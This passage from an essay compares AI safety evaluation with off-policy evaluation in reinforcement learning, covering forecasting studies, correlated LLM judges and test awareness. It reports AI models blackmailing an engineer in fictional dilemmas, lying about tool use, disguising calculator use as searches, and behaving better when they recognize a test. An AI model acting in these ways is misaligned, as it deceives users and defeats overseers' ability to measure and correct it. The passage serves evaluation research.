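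Wang and colleagues then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. One of them, the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. These are correlations, so some other effect of the training could explain them.

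Auditors might therefore do either better or worse on planted traits than on natural ones, so an analyst can't correct for the difference by lowering every score. Checking models for damage would at least remove one source of error. Wang and colleagues set out five criteria and report that none of 11 earlier studies covered all of them. They say Marks and colleagues and AuditBench measured only how often the trait appeared. This slightly understates what AuditBench measured, since it has an appendix on unintended behaviors and the loss of instruction-following ability.

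The altered simulators used to test OPE selectors have a similar weakness, since they may be easier to judge than realistic candidates.

### Comparing forecasts with later behavior

OPE researchers check an estimate in a simulator by running the target policy. The equivalent for an AI system is to forecast its behavior, release it and compare the forecast with what happens. Few evaluations have been tested this way. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark covering 37 behaviors but leaves it to future work to compare the scores with incident reports and user complaints.

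#### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

A behavior that never appears in 1,000 test queries might still appear among millions of real ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability p that the model's response to that query shows the behavior. This probability can be measurable even if no sampled response has shown the behavior. They convert it to a score

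ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the relationship between the highest scores and the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for many distributions.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. A straight line means that every further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds again. The exponent is then about −2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which is a forecast probability of about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores.

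One test of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more serious error because it could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

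However, the "deployment" in these tests was just more queries from the same AI-written set. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when real users ask different things. In OPE terms, the log came from the right distribution but was too small. Their results support extrapolating to more queries of the same kind, but not to new conditions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a similar problem, estimating the probability of rare language model outputs. For most of the queries in a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers could choose how to sample the outputs, an advantage they would lack in OPE, where they must use an existing log. But 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability of one in a million, so this check is weakest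 for the rarest outputs, where the method would be most useful.

#### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from production traffic, meaning real users' conversations, in December 2025. A larger study followed in June 2026, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method works as follows:

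1. Sample recent conversations between users and the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next response.
4. Use fixed AI graders to count how often the responses show each kind of misbehavior. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare.

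This is very close to off-policy evaluation, with the old model as the behavior policy and the new one as the target policy. The researchers can run the new model from the logged situations, so they don't need importance weights. But they simulate only one response, and the situations still come from conversations with the old model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and registered the forecasts before release. They later revised the forecasts to make the simulation more realistic, but did so before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

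OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts for three models. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. In GPT-5.4's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult prompts don't represent average use.

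The correlation looks less impressive beside a very simple alternative, which is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. With the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have one of 0.87. Both are high mainly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. On the measure that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, the simulation did not beat the simple alternative. It was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on average. Four examples, in cases per 100,000 responses, show how mixed the results were:

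| Behavior | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful when behavior changed. In eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. But an analyst doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation.

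The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Analysts doing off-policy evaluation can rarely separate simulator errors from poor coverage this cleanly, because doing so requires data from the target policy.

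Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is also the study's only example of a natural trait that the automated audit would have detected before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

People outside OpenAI can try a weaker version of the method using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. In about 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would do better.

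#### What later observation leaves out

The forecast and the outcome in OpenAI's study depended on the same AI graders. If a grader never recognizes a certain kind of deception, the predicted and measured rates are both zero and the forecast looks perfect. The test of policy-value estimators on randomized trials had the same problem, because the reference value and the estimates shared noise.

Predictions can also be checked against later behavior only for models that companies release. If a company holds back the models that do badly in tests, nobody learns whether the tests correctly predicted how those models would behave in use. Failures too rare to appear in the sample can't be checked either. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. A forecast of a catastrophic failure is meant to help prevent it, so waiting to see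 whether the failure happens would defeat the purpose.

### Agreement between evaluators

When the truth is unknown, agreement between several evaluators is useful only if they don't all make the same mistakes. AI companies now often use AI models to judge other models' responses, and they can ask several judges at little expense, but those judges may share mistakes and so agree when they are wrong. The doubly robust and FQE estimates in the sepsis study had the same weakness.

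Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Ten judges, made from five openly available models with two styles of prompt each, compared pairs of responses whose correct ranking was known. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges counted for about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, because with this correlation the formula never exceeds 1/0.206, or about 4.9.

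More accurate judges weren't more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on about 5%, instead of 0.6%. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. Combining these leading models with weaker ones gave more independent evidence, but on one of the two datasets, the majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate.

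*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports another test, in which nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. An evaluator who treated unanimity as proof would have accepted all 51 wrong verdicts.

Shared errors can also favor particular models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an AI judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The equivalent in off-policy evaluation is a fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) run that favors FQE candidates.

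Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how much the judges' errors overlap. This makes agreement between judges more informative, but it again requires some ground truth. The measurement also covers only examples like those in the trusted set. Judges could share different mistakes in conditions where nobody has checked their answers.

#### When training improves only the test score

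Disagreement between evaluators can be more informative than agreement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a test in which a model faces a fictional ethical dilemma and can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples of good behavior in them.

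Training on about 10,000 examples reduced the misbehavior rate on this test only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But the training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, even though the problem looked almost solved on this test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

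In another training set, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on this set improved the test score as much as the large set of similar dilemmas had, with only 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. So two models could have nearly the same test score and behave differently elsewhere.

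Training a model on the test is like training a Q-function by minimizing Bellman residuals and then judging it by Bellman error. In both cases, the score becomes a poor guide because training has targeted it directly. The separate audit was useful because nobody had trained the model on it. However, Anthropic describes audits such as Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment. If developers repeatedly adjusted their training to improve the audit score, they could expect the same problem.

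### Where the parallel fails

The comparison with OPE explains why validation is difficult, but AI evaluators lack several of the tools that OPE analysts can use.

#### Coverage has no agreed measure

In OPE, the occupancy ratio can be hard to estimate, but its meaning is clear. Almost every long conversation with an AI system is unique, so a similar ratio for conversations would depend on which ones count as alike, and researchers have no agreed way to decide that.

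A test may not predict how a model will respond to an untested prompt, even if the wording is similar. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) added one sentence to a prompt, indicating that it was an alignment test. The models' average willingness to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 13.43 points, and it fell in all 20 models. By most measures of similarity, the two prompts would seem close enough for results with the added sentence to predict behavior without it.

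The relevant conditions also include the software around the model, such as its instructions and tools. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes an experiment where the same surrounding software raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. So an evaluator can't tell from one model which differences in conditions will matter for another. The paper recommends that evaluators always report the exact configuration they tested and which claims about real use their evidence supports.

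OpenAI's simulation avoids part of the problem by sampling real conversations instead of defining which ones are alike. This works only while future conversations resemble recent ones, and people may use a more capable model for new purposes.

#### No equation links tested and untested behavior

An analyst can use the Bellman equation to show that a Q-function is wrong without knowing the true one. Nothing comparable links an AI system's behavior in one situation to its behavior in another. If a model deceives users in 2% of programming tasks, it could deceive them in 0%, 2% or 50% of medical conversations, and any of these rates would be consistent with the test results.

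Most OPE selectors have no direct equivalent for predicting untested AI behavior. A tournament can use one candidate to expose another's errors because both must satisfy the same equation. Forecasts of an AI system's behavior share no such equation, so two of them can disagree completely and the test data may give no reason to prefer either.

Jones and colleagues' straight line, which describes how the highest risk grows with more queries of the same kind, is the closest thing to such an equation. An evaluator can validate it in the ordinary way, by fitting it to some of the test queries and forecasting the rest. But it can't be used to predict the risk from a different kind of query.

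#### A model may recognize a test

An AI system may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, whereas the physics of a simulated robot is the same whether or not anyone is recording. We could describe this as a coverage problem by treating "looks like a test" as part of the state. If every test looks like a test, the log contains no examples of situations that don't, and running more of the same tests won't add any.

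In a March 2026 post with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, OpenAI acknowledged that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from 2025, GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo Research said it couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than in real use.

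More recently, Apollo Research observed awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, the news site Forkast reported. These figures count only cases in which a model states its awareness, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognizes fewer tests.

Tests based on real conversations seem harder to recognize than traditional tests, at least for GPT-5.2. When Williams and colleagues asked the model to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.1% of simulated conversations, close to its 5.4% rate for real ones.

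*Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems if an AI recognizes most tests but not all. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognize about ten, and evaluators would have a 65% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. With 10,000 tests, the chance would be almost 100%.

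Finding a failure is easier than estimating how common it is. If a model misbehaves in only 0.1% of tests, its error rate could look acceptable, even though it might misbehave 10% of the time in real use. Evaluators would still have to take seriously the few failures they find.

#### What test results can still show

A failure in a realistic test is useful evidence even if coverage is poor, because it shows that the system can fail in that way. The blackmail test, for example, used fictional dilemmas, but its results led Anthropic to find a gap in its safety training, which had been mostly ordinary chat, with almost no tool use.

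If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate in similar situations is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This figure doesn't apply to different situations, or to a model that behaved well because it recognized the tests. But many uses of a new model resemble earlier ones, which is why GPT-5.2's failure rates were a good forecast of GPT-5.4's.

Improving a test score can improve real behavior if the test is close enough to real use. OpenAI, in an account of its safeguards for models that work on long tasks, describes pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents and turning the observed failures into tests. Improving the model's scores on these tests led to safer behavior in production. But Kutasov and colleagues' training on fictional dilemmas improved the test score without a similar benefit outside the test. One likely reason is that OpenAI's tests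 came from failures in real use, so doing well on them required fixing problems that users would encounter.
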